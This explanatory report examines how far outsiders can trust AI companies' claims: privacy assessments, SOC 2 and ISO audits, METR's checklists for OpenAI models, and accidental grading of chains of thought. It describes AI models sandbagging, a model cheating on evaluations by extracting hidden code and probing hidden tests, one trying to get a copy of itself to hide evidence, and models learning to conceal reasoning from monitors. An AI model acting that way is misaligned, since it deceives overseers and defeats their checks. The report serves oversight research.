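In May 2023 the FTC issued an order to show cause, which required Meta (formerly Facebook) to explain why the agency should not tighten the 2020 order. Relying in part on the independent assessor's reports, the FTC alleged that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy program. It said that the seriousness of the worst deficiencies and the "sheer number of total gaps and weaknesses" created substantial risks to the public (quoted in WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three*, 2023). Under the earlier orders, newspaper reports had prompted the FTC's main investigations of Google and Facebook, even though the agency had PwC's assessments on file.

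According to the law firm ZwillGen, the FTC also alleged that Facebook had promised parents control over their children's contacts in the Messenger Kids app, but that coding errors let children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. A manager could have said in good faith that the parental controls worked. An assessor would have had to try the group functions or read the code to learn that they did not.

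The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also proposed to bar Meta from releasing new or modified products until an independent assessor was satisfied that its privacy program was sound, according to Fortune's *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations* (2023). Meta would then need the assessor's approval to release products, which would give it a much stronger reason to influence the assessor's opinion.

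Meta contested the action in a heavily redacted filing of April 2024, arguing that it had addressed all of the assessor's 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment affirmed the design of its program (Meta, 2024). At a hearing that November, its lawyer told the commissioners that only the federal court could modify the 2020 order (FTC, 2024). Both sides cited the independent assessor in their favour. Because the relevant passages are not public, it is unclear whether Protiviti tested Meta's fixes or accepted Meta's account of them.

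## Security certificates: SOC 2 reports and ISO standards at AI companies

The main security examinations that AI companies show their customers are SOC 2, which American accountants carry out, and those for two international standards, ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO/IEC 42001 on the management of AI. An outside body writes the criteria for these examinations, whereas Facebook wrote the criteria for its own privacy assessments. But the company still decides which of its systems the auditor examines and which controls to present.

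### How a SOC 2 examination works

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) examination is an attestation engagement, like PwC's work for Facebook. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria. The reports carry a notice restricting who may use them, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has put its own online. That report, *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), shows how the examination proceeds.

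The company first decides what the accountant will examine. METR chose the platform where it runs its evaluations and left out developer sandboxes, where staff try out code, and other non-production accounts. The company also picks the categories of criteria. According to the accounting firm Baker Tilly, every SOC 2 includes security, and management can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy; METR added none of these.

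Next the company describes the system, including its software, staff, data and security commitments, and lists the controls it believes satisfy each criterion. For the criterion on outside threats, METR's list included firewalls, a yearly review of the firewall rules and an intrusion detection system. The company is responsible for this description, but Linford & Co, an audit firm, reports that the auditor often drafts it for the company to review.

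METR's management then asserted, "to the best of our knowledge and belief", that the description was fair and the controls were suitably designed. The accountant, Insight Assurance of Tampa, Florida, examined both claims and gave a favourable opinion with reasonable assurance.

METR runs its platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Insight Assurance did not examine Amazon's controls and assumed in its opinion that they work. To check on Amazon, METR monitors the service and reads Amazon's SOC 2 report once a year. A customer who relies on METR's report is therefore also relying on another auditor's report about Amazon.

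### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

Schellman's *SOC 2 Guidance Observations and Attestation Update* (2011) explains that a Type 1 report covers a single date and a Type 2 report covers a period. METR's report is Type 1. Insight Assurance signed it on 16 December 2025, but the opinion covers only 1 August 2025. It concludes that the controls were designed well enough to meet the criteria if they operated effectively. It doesn't cover whether staff followed the controls from day to day, which a Type 2 report would.

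Fragment's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2025) is a public example from the same auditor. Fragment makes ledger software for companies that move money. The report covers the three months from 10 February to 10 May 2025 and lists the auditor's test and result for each control.

Most of the tests are inspections. The auditor read the records for a sample of software changes to check that staff had approved them before release. It read the written policy and then the list of people with access to check who could use the encryption keys. It looked at Fragment's compliance tool, software that gathers evidence for audits, to check that the company encrypted customers' stored data.

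The auditor established through inquiry and a look at the records that some controls had not operated during the period. Fragment had done its annual risk assessment and supplier reviews in January, a few weeks before the period began. The auditor confirmed this with management and entered "No testing performed". Fragment also hired nobody during the three-month period, so the auditor did not test its background checks. The auditor disclosed these gaps in its opinion letter but did not modify the opinion. A customer who knew only that Fragment had a clean Type 2 report would probably assume that the auditor had tested more than it did.

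Auditors may also use re-performance in a SOC 2 examination, but Insight Assurance did not use it for Fragment's monitoring controls. One of those controls is a yearly penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the company's systems. The auditor read the latest penetration test report but did not repeat the test, as re-performance would have required.

### Removing a departed employee's access

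METR's procedures require the operations team to remove a departing employee's access to all the systems in scope within three days. The relevant AICPA criterion, CC6.2, requires companies to remove credentials "when user access is no longer authorized" but sets no deadline. To meet the criterion, METR listed a control under which the company completes a termination checklist for each departing employee, so that access ends within the company's own time limit. It also listed a quarterly review of everyone's access, which should catch an account that the checklist missed, though perhaps three months late.

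To test this control for a Type 2 report, the accountant would draw a sample from a list of everyone who left during the period and compare each person's last day with the date the company closed their account.

As with the release reviews, she should not draw the sample from the completed forms. She should draw it from payroll records, and from invoices for contractors who are not on the payroll. She should take the closing date from the system's own log, because a tick on a checklist is a colleague's statement that he closed the account. The strongest test would be re-performance, in which somebody tries to log in with the old credentials.

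Sample size also matters. Suppose forty people left during the year and four kept their access past the deadline. A random sample of five leavers would miss all four about 57% of the time, and a sample of twenty about 5% of the time.

Windsor Group AG (2026), a data software company, uses the same sentence about termination checklists in its SOC 2 report, but its time limit is "24 business hours". If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, which is no stricter than METR's three days, and a person dismissed on a Friday morning might keep access until Wednesday. An auditor could find that both companies always met their deadlines, but a customer would still need to read the exact wording to learn how long a dismissed employee could keep access.

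### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

The two ISO standards apply to management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to handle a type of risk. ISO 27001 covers risks to information security. An annex to its 2022 edition lists 93 controls, which *What Certifications Anthropic Holds*, from the consultancy site Claude Implementation, divides into organisational, people, physical and technological controls. ISO 42001, published in December 2023, covers the risks of developing and using AI. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a company that follows it must decide who is responsible for what, examine the risks, keep a record of its decisions, track how well things are working and deal with any problems that appear.

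Vaidya (2026), in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, explains that the newer standard, ISO 42001, follows a template shared by all ISO management standards, so a company that already has ISO 27001 will find most of the layout familiar. The evidence differs in that ISO 42001 certifiers also look at the company's assessments of how its AI systems could affect people. One of the main documents they audit is the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the annex controls it uses and explains why it left out the others.

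Private certification bodies, not ISO itself, do the audits, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Certifiers also return for surveillance audits. AWS obtained its ISO 42001 certificate for four named AI services in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

A SOC 2 audit produces an accountant's opinion, not a certification, although companies often call it one. The report also includes a description of the system and, if it is a Type 2 report, the tests and their results. An ISO certificate states that the company conformed to the standard and gives the scope, but its readers generally see none of the evidence.

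### What OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold

OpenAI lists its reports and certificates in its *Trust Portal*, *Security & privacy* and *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of products. Anthropic has a shorter list on its support site. IBM has an accredited certificate for Granite, its family of openly licensed language models.

| Company | Report or certificate | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2, 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 | API and ChatGPT business products; security, availability, confidentiality and privacy |
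| OpenAI | ISO 27001 | Business products, including the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex |
| OpenAI | ISO 42001 | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 | Commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API |
| IBM | ISO 42001 | The management system for the Granite language models |

*An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model. Codex is OpenAI's coding assistant.*

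When it announced its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, Anthropic (2025) said that Schellman Compliance had issued it and that the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body, had accredited Schellman. A doubtful reader could ask Schellman for outside confirmation. On its support site, Anthropic gives neither the auditor nor the period for its SOC 2 reports. OpenAI gives the period but says only that the auditor is an independent third party.

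Only authenticated users of the portal can read OpenAI's SOC 2 report and judge the tests in it. Everyone else must rely on OpenAI's statement that an auditor it doesn't name examined its controls, so for the general public the report is another company representation. OpenAI has good reasons to keep a detailed account of its defences from attackers, and not every company could safely publish as METR did. But outsiders should give more weight to a report they can read, or to a certifier they can contact, than to a badge on a website.

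One badge on OpenAI's security page, STAR Level 1, is labeled "Self-Assessment" and does not represent an outside examination. The page lists it under "Our accreditations" and says OpenAI's products have "been evaluated" by the STAR registry, which the Cloud Security Alliance runs.

### Safety claims outside the scope

None of the scopes in the table establishes that a foreign intelligence service could not steal an AI company's model weights, though a company may say this to reassure the public. The SOC 2 criterion on outside threats does not specify the skill or funding of the attackers that controls must stop. A company could run firewalls, intrusion detection and yearly reviews without fault and still have its weights stolen by a state.

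The certificates probably have some relevance to the security of model weights. Models that serve customers run on production systems, so controls on those systems are likely to protect some copies of the weights. But OpenAI's SOC 2 and ISO 27001 listings name products, and an outsider cannot tell from them whether the auditor examined the computers on which researchers train new models, or the copies kept there. A company could commit to stopping state attackers and ask an auditor to test the controls, but the auditor would then need people who know how such attackers work.

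Most claims about a model's behaviour or history also fall outside the scope of these certificates. An auditor who confirms that a company promptly closes old accounts learns nothing about whether staff trained a model to hide its abilities. ISO 42001 comes closer to covering such claims, because OpenAI and IBM have models in scope and the standard requires companies to assess AI risks. But the certifier checks the company's process, so a company can test a model rigorously, find that it is dangerous and keep its certificate. Anthropic described its certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying and reducing risks, and counted "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the elements. That is compatible with CEPA's caution that the certificate does not guarantee that people cannot misuse Claude, Anthropic's model.

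Even ordinary security failures can happen outside the boundary. In March 2026 attackers stole an API key (a secret code that lets software use a model) from METR. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers had kept the key on a personal cloud server, which a flaw in an application had exposed to the internet. Over three weeks the attackers used up about $600,000 worth of free credits from the model's developer. METR believes they accessed no sensitive information.

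A researcher's personal server was almost certainly outside the system that Insight Assurance had examined, although METR does not make that connection. The examination was also Type 1, meaning it assessed controls on a single date, in this case seven months earlier. The favourable opinion could therefore have been entirely correct. METR responded by tightening its rules on keeping credentials on machines it does not own. Credentials on such machines would also have been hard to find using the checklist for departing staff.

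In May an independent security researcher found a bug in METR's public transcript viewer that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data, some of it sensitive. METR found no sign that attackers had exploited it. The researcher found the bug by testing the system directly, which auditors don't do when they judge the design of controls from documents.

### Does the company set its own bar?

Critics of these examinations can make much the same complaint that Gray made about Facebook, because the company draws the boundary of the examination, chooses the optional categories, writes the controls and sets its own deadlines.

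Defenders can answer that the company does not write the criteria. The responsible AICPA committee publishes drafts for public comment, according to AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), and the profession's rules treat the resulting criteria as suitable by definition. Facebook's nine assertions did not have that status. The auditor must also judge whether the controls are adequate to meet the criteria. For example, if a company gave itself a year to close a former employee's account, the auditor should refuse to call that control suitably designed, even if the company met its deadline.

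The auditors are checked too. According to The State of AI, an industry website, accounting firms undergo peer review, and accreditation bodies assess ISO 27001 certifiers against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The checks for AI certificates are newer. A standard for ISO 42001 certifiers appeared in 2025, and CEPA reports that the UK's accreditation service accredited its first ISO 42001 certifier, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026.

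The defence is sound for the criteria themselves, since a company cannot drop the requirement to remove old credentials just because it is inconvenient. Sampling also helps, because it may reveal that a company ignores its own checklist. But neither published criteria nor accreditation forces a company to include its research computers, and even a perfect sample from the production system contains nothing from outside it. To judge how demanding the examination was, a reader should check which systems it covered, and then which dates, before reading the opinion.

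### The Delve allegations

All of this assumes that the evidence is real and that the auditor looked at it. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, had produced fake evidence and written auditors' conclusions on behalf of firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* described Delve as a $300 million company backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, and reported a further claim that it had generated identical audit reports for different clients.

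Inc. reports that Delve disputed the accusations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to the trade site Infinity Compliance. Inc. and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) both present the accusations as unproven.

Delve's point about templates is fair, because shared wording is weak evidence of fraud. METR and Windsor describe their termination checklists in the same words, though METR lists a different compliance platform, Vanta. The management assertion in Fragment's report still has "«Client»" where the company's name should be. Such template text does suggest that managers may sign assertions without reading them closely, which weakens those assertions as evidence.

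The claim that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions is more serious, and templates would not explain it. An investigator could test it by comparing when the auditors received the evidence with when someone drafted their findings. She could also ask clients whether particular controls had ever existed.

Compliance software creates a risk even when nobody cheats, because an auditor who looks for evidence in it relies on it to report the state of the company's systems correctly. Fragment's auditor, for example, inspected the compliance tool for evidence of encryption, vulnerability scans and yearly self-assessments. An auditor can reduce this reliance by checking a few items in the underlying system herself.

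IANS warns that if the allegations against Delve are accurate, the companies that relied on the certificates may be liable. Some of those companies could have sincerely told their own customers that an independent auditor had tested their controls.

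## OpenAI's answers to METR's questions about its models

The certificates in the last section cover very little of how a company trained its models. An evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities needs to know about its training, because training can make the test results misleading. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, it sent the company a list of questions about how training might have affected the results. METR could measure the model's behavior on its tests, but it relied partly on OpenAI's answers for assurance that the measurements were not misleading.

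### What METR measured and what it had to ask

METR examined whether GPT-5 could help cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. OpenAI published METR's tentative conclusions in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model. METR thought GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to strategically mislead them about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to survive and operate independently of people, which METR calls rogue replication. It expected the same of a model about as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 was ahead of o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

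The main measurement behind these conclusions was the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR first estimates the human times for a set of software tasks, mostly by having contractors do them. It then has the model attempt the tasks and finds the time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, and o3's was 1 hour 30 minutes.

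A low figure is reassuring only if the model was doing its best. OpenAI might have trained it to do badly at such tasks, or the model might have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI might also have had tools that made the same model perform much better. METR called its questions about these possibilities the "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers with increasing METR's confidence that the results were not misleading.

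METR sent OpenAI another checklist in November 2025, when it evaluated the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table combines the published summaries from both evaluations. "Monitorable" means that someone reading the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, could tell what the model was doing.

| Assumption METR needed | OpenAI's assertion, as summarised | Related evidence METR gathered itself |
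|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or otherwise make the results misleading | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | Comparison with earlier models; a search of some chains of thought for sandbagging |
| The same | There was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning in the chain of thought | The style and content of the chains of thought, but no evidence of how OpenAI trained the model |
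| The model's ability to sandbag, and to sabotage research or tamper with tests, was unlikely to be a large jump over existing models | The measured capabilities fit the trend expected from the growth in training compute | Comparison with METR's own trend in time horizons |
| The same | There was no particular reason to think the chains of thought less monitorable than METR would assume | Automated monitoring of some chains of thought, with some human review |
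| METR's results agreed with the evidence OpenAI's researchers had | OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results | METR's impressions of the model, which it compared with scores OpenAI supplied |
| The same | For GPT-5, no known technique or internal tool drastically improved performance; for Codex-Max, OpenAI had shared any that did | For Codex-Max, trials of two other software set-ups, which seemed to do worse than METR's own |
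| Codex-Max only: the model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight | None reported |
| Codex-Max only: METR's forecasting assumptions were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | METR had chosen one assumption, a 60-day lag, before OpenAI shared anything about it |

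*The third column lists evidence that bears on the assertions. It did not amount to verification.*

METR wrote of OpenAI's assertions about Codex-Max, "We have not independently verified these statements", and said it had assumed they were true for its assessment.

One entry in the published Codex-Max table appears to be left over from the earlier table. The assertion about monitorable chains of thought refers to those of GPT-5, although every other assertion about a named model refers to Codex-Max. Readers cannot tell whether METR copied the line from the earlier table or OpenAI's answer concerned the older model.

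### Chains of thought as a check

METR could inspect GPT-5's chains of thought for signs of sandbagging. During the evaluation it ran an automated monitor, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, over those from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, according to OpenAI. METR staff also read some of the chains of thought and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and adapted its approach to the type of evaluation. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was doing. These abilities are part of what a model would need to underperform selectively.

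METR's check on Codex-Max was smaller, covering 81 transcripts. Of these, 31 came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that contributes to the time horizon, and 50 came from scenarios that test for misconduct or plans to subvert oversight. METR staff read 30 of those 50 by hand. A GPT-5-based monitor covered the rest of the sample and flagged seven runs, but staff judged all seven to be false alarms. In earlier trials, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

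If the model had openly considered sandbagging in one in a hundred research runs, a random sample of 31 would have contained no example about 73% of the time. METR drew no confident conclusion from the transcripts and described its evidence against deliberate deception by the model as weak.

The check also depends on OpenAI's answer about how it trained the model. If training had taught the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought, the transcripts would have looked clean whether or not the model was sandbagging. The transcripts therefore support METR's conclusion only to the extent that OpenAI's answer was accurate, and METR had no direct evidence about the training.

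The combined evidence was stronger than any single piece. To fake METR's results, a model would have had to do so consistently across hundreds of runs without leaving a trace. METR thought this was probably far beyond GPT-5 and would have required an unlikely leap in ability. But METR also cited OpenAI's background information as a reason to think no such leap had happened.

### If the model's abilities had been suppressed

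The first assertion in the table, that nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, measurably affects METR's conclusion about Codex-Max. To assess whether OpenAI's models might become dangerous over the following six months, METR started from the measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and applied a range of growth rates estimated from OpenAI's past models. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similar model internally for 60 days. At the pessimistic end of the range, METR projected a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

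METR believed that most reasonable ways of doing this calculation would give a figure under 20 hours, and that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would not be capable enough for either rogue replication or a tenfold acceleration of AI research. It therefore judged the risk to be low, unless the trend suddenly broke.

Suppose that the assertion was false and the model's real horizon was *k* times the measured one. If the growth rates stay the same, the projection grows by the same factor:

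pessimistic projection = *k* × 13.4 hours

This passes 20 hours once *k* reaches about 1.5, so the 20-hour limit would fail if the model had shown METR only two-thirds of its real horizon. If it had shown only a quarter, its real horizon would already have been almost 11 hours, and the pessimistic projection for April would have been about 54 hours.

Neither result would show that the model was dangerous, since METR did not claim that danger begins at 20 hours, but either would have removed METR's stated reason for calling the risk low. METR's view of the model as it stood in November depended less on the assertion, because the real horizon would have had to be more than seven times the measured one to reach 20 hours.

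Some evidence suggested that OpenAI had not suppressed Codex-Max's performance on METR's tests. The model failed all five attempts at each of two long programming tasks, as GPT-5 had. Its results also fitted the trend and agreed with its scores on other benchmarks, which should have been noticeably better if OpenAI had weakened the model only on METR's tests.

That evidence is less useful for ruling out a general weakening of the model's software skills, which would have lowered all the scores together. METR would also have seen a result on the trend line if OpenAI had made an unusually strong model and then weakened it. OpenAI had a commercial reason not to weaken a coding product, but it could in theory have released a weakened model and kept a stronger one for its own researchers. METR's concern included use inside the company and theft of the weights, so the stronger model would have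 been the important one.

### Confidentiality and the missing wording

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and said that it had not changed the report's conclusions or tone because of the review. METR could also freely publish anything that relied only on access that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

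The redactions affected OpenAI's assertions. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted from its GPT-5 report: additional details and specific language about the checklist, some longer extracts from chains of thought, and some context about an interim report that OpenAI received on 1 August. He too said that the redactions had not affected the conclusions.

It is hard to judge how much OpenAI committed itself to without the wording of its full answers, which may have been stricter or looser than the published summaries. The summaries contain several qualifiers. OpenAI denied "direct" training pressure, which leaves room for indirect pressure, and it denied "known" evidence against METR's results. It mentioned only techniques that "drastically" improve performance, so a tool that made the model 50% better might not count, even though the calculation above shows that an improvement of that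 size would have been enough to exceed METR's limit.

Unlike a representation letter under ISA 580, the published tables do not identify who at OpenAI gave the answers. They also omit what that person checked before replying. These details would help an outsider judge whether they were in a position to know the answers.

METR was also working quickly. It received its first version of Codex-Max on 4 November and sent the checklist the next day. OpenAI answered the most critical parts on 10 November. On 11 November it told METR that a version supplied four days earlier was final, but the next day it said that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR's published timeline includes no answers to the rest of the checklist.

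OpenAI's first message led METR to think it had the right model in working order. A day later, OpenAI corrected this by telling METR about the bug without being asked. METR could adjust because it had not yet finished its work.

METR also accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free access to models. This removes a financial incentive to give a favourable opinion, but METR still depends on companies' cooperation, which may make it reluctant to press them.

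### GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026

After GPT-5, METR began to extend its assessments from single models to whole companies. *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists information requested from the companies as part of the evidence METR planned to use. METR replaced the checklist with a longer questionnaire, developed for a pilot review of four companies in early 2026. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied updated answers on the questionnaire's key claims.

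OpenAI also gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, access to raw chains of thought, and a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding software. The summary does not explain "railfree", but the word suggests a version without some of the usual safeguards. If so, METR could compare the two versions and see for itself whether those safeguards lowered the scores. It would still have had to rely on OpenAI to say what had been removed, and the comparison would not have revealed a weakness that both versions shared.

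The guide to Codex is relevant to a different assertion, that OpenAI had shared any tool that greatly improved performance. An evaluator with the company's own set-up can run it and compare the results, so on this question METR relied a little less on OpenAI's statements than it had the year before.

But METR's main measurement broke down. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts:

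| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

For Codex-Max, the same choice had moved the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR did not regard any of the three new figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not allow fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it.

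For GPT-5 in 2025, METR had a usable measurement of its own and asked OpenAI whether anything made that measurement misleading. In 2026, METR had no reliable measurement and relied partly on scores from OpenAI. The 2026 conclusion may well be right, but it depended more on OpenAI than the 2025 one did, even though METR had better access.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because a company that detects and reports embarrassing behaviour is more likely to catch something worse. It credited the detection partly to OpenAI's "refraining from training against the chain of thought". But if future models seemed better behaved, METR would worry that they had merely learned to evade the monitoring. It said an ordinary pre-release evaluation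 could not settle this, because that would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

### Graders that saw chains of thought by mistake

Anthropic and OpenAI have both discovered that they did not know exactly how they had trained some of their models. The errors concerned reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader has access to the model's chain of thought, it may give a lower score to an attempt in which the model writes down a plan to cheat. The model may then learn to cheat without writing down its plans. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind because it uses chains of thought to detect misbehaviour.

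In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed an error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected customers. The code that calculated the model's rewards had access to its chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes were limited to using a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and technical exercises. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave the 8% figure in its discussion of Mythos Preview, and it may not apply to the other two.

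Anthropic did not know how much this had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task unnoticed, the success rate in runs with long chains of thought had risen from about zero for earlier models to about 3.8%. The error could have caused this rise, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than the earlier models. In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, which suggests that it was not hiding useful information in odd phrasing.

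Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes two of them (CoT stands for chain of thought). One was a technical error that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples in the training of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end. The other, with Claude Opus 4, seems to have come from confusion inside the company about whether it wanted to avoid training against the CoT at all. Redwood also noted in Anthropic's favour that Anthropic's risk report does not rely heavily on chains of thought.

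OpenAI's disclosure followed on 7 May 2026. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community site Skool, lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. The grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories, the records of the model's attempts. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found the error after it built a system to detect this type of training automatically and ran it on past training runs.

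Anthropic did not explain in its account how it had found its own error. Redwood guessed that a reviewer would probably have caught it by reading 100 random samples of what the graders received, which would take a few hours. If 8% of samples expose a chain of thought, the chance that 100 random samples include at least one is over 99.9%. At 1.5%, the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the chance is about 78%. At 0.01%, it is about 1%, so finding the smaller Opus 4.6 error would have required an automated scan or a lot of luck.

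Redwood also suggested a test in which engineers alter the chain of thought in a random set of trajectories, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the scores change. If the scores change by more than the grader's normal variation, the chain of thought is affecting them. An outside auditor with enough access could run the same test instead of asking staff whether they believed the graders could not see the chain of thought.

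### Redwood's review of OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI concluded that its mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected how far people could rely on the models' chains of thought. It showed Redwood a draft of its findings before publication and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood mostly agreed with the conclusion. Its reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have felt about deploying the models.

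The two main pieces of evidence were that access to the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly steady during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that its monitorability score was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood was concerned about effects too rare to show up in these averages. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only then. Since the grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, these cases would make up 0.0015% of the total, or about one in 67,000. (The review gives a figure ten times larger, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing either of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI staff told the reviewer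 that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed such warning signs.

OpenAI gave a partial answer, describing experiments in which various amounts of training did not change various properties of chains of thought. All but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. But OpenAI had not tested the property Redwood cared about most, whether a model occasionally reveals bad intentions. The total amount of reinforcement learning is a trade secret, so Redwood could not work out how much effect even a slight bias in the grader might have had.

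An experiment in METR's *Notes* gives some reason for caution about even small amounts of training. METR fine-tuned four models on small sets of examples in which the model followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought. On unfamiliar tasks, the models' average success at controlling their chains of thought rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. However, METR trained for this control directly, whereas OpenAI's graders saw chains of thought by accident and seem mostly to have ignored them.

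Redwood said that its verdict depended on how much readers trusted OpenAI. The analysis looked very reasonable if they assumed that the missing details supported OpenAI, somewhat weaker if they ignored every claim OpenAI had not defended, and "absolutely not convincing" if they assumed that OpenAI had chosen what to report in order to persuade them. Redwood worked from the post and conversations with staff, so its review is good evidence that OpenAI's reasoning was sound, but weaker evidence that OpenAI described the facts accurately.

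### Did the disclosures contradict earlier statements?

These disclosures do not show that OpenAI misinformed METR in 2025 when it asserted that there had been no direct training pressure on GPT-5 or Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning. Neither model is on the reported list of affected models. GPT-5.1 Instant is on the list and shares a version number with Codex-Max, but METR asked about Codex-Max. Even for an affected model, it would be hard to say whether the assertion was false, because a grader that could see the chain of thought may not have created any pressure to hide misaligned reasoning.

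OpenAI's answers to METR in early 2026 may conflict with the disclosure. OpenAI took part in METR's pilot review, which covered 16 February to 16 March, and published its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March. If OpenAI told METR during those weeks that no grader had seen that model's chains of thought, it was wrong. But the executive summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does not identify the model OpenAI shared or the company's answers about training, so there is no statement to compare with the disclosure.

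In June, METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had admitted to training against it by accident. The praise and the admission are compatible if METR was referring to OpenAI's policy, or to GPT-5.6 Sol in particular. METR's summary does not mention the earlier error or reproduce OpenAI's updated answers, so readers cannot tell whether METR asked if the new detection system had checked GPT-5.6 Sol.

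In its earlier criticism of Anthropic, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure. Redwood based this partly on how frankly OpenAI's models discussed misbehaviour, and partly on having heard that staff were working hard on the problem. OpenAI announced its error within weeks. The staff probably were working hard, but hearing so was no substitute for scanning the training runs.

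Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 was incomplete. It reported the small technical error, but Anthropic disclosed only later that a second error had affected the same model. Redwood says the second error went unnoticed for a long time, and nothing in the documents suggests that Anthropic knew of it when it published the card.

Honest errors of this kind make asking much less useful. Before OpenAI ran its scan, a manager could have denied in good faith that any grader had seen a chain of thought, and that denial would have left the auditor in the earlier example at 80%. She would learn more by asking how the company would know if it had made this mistake, and then requesting the results of that check.

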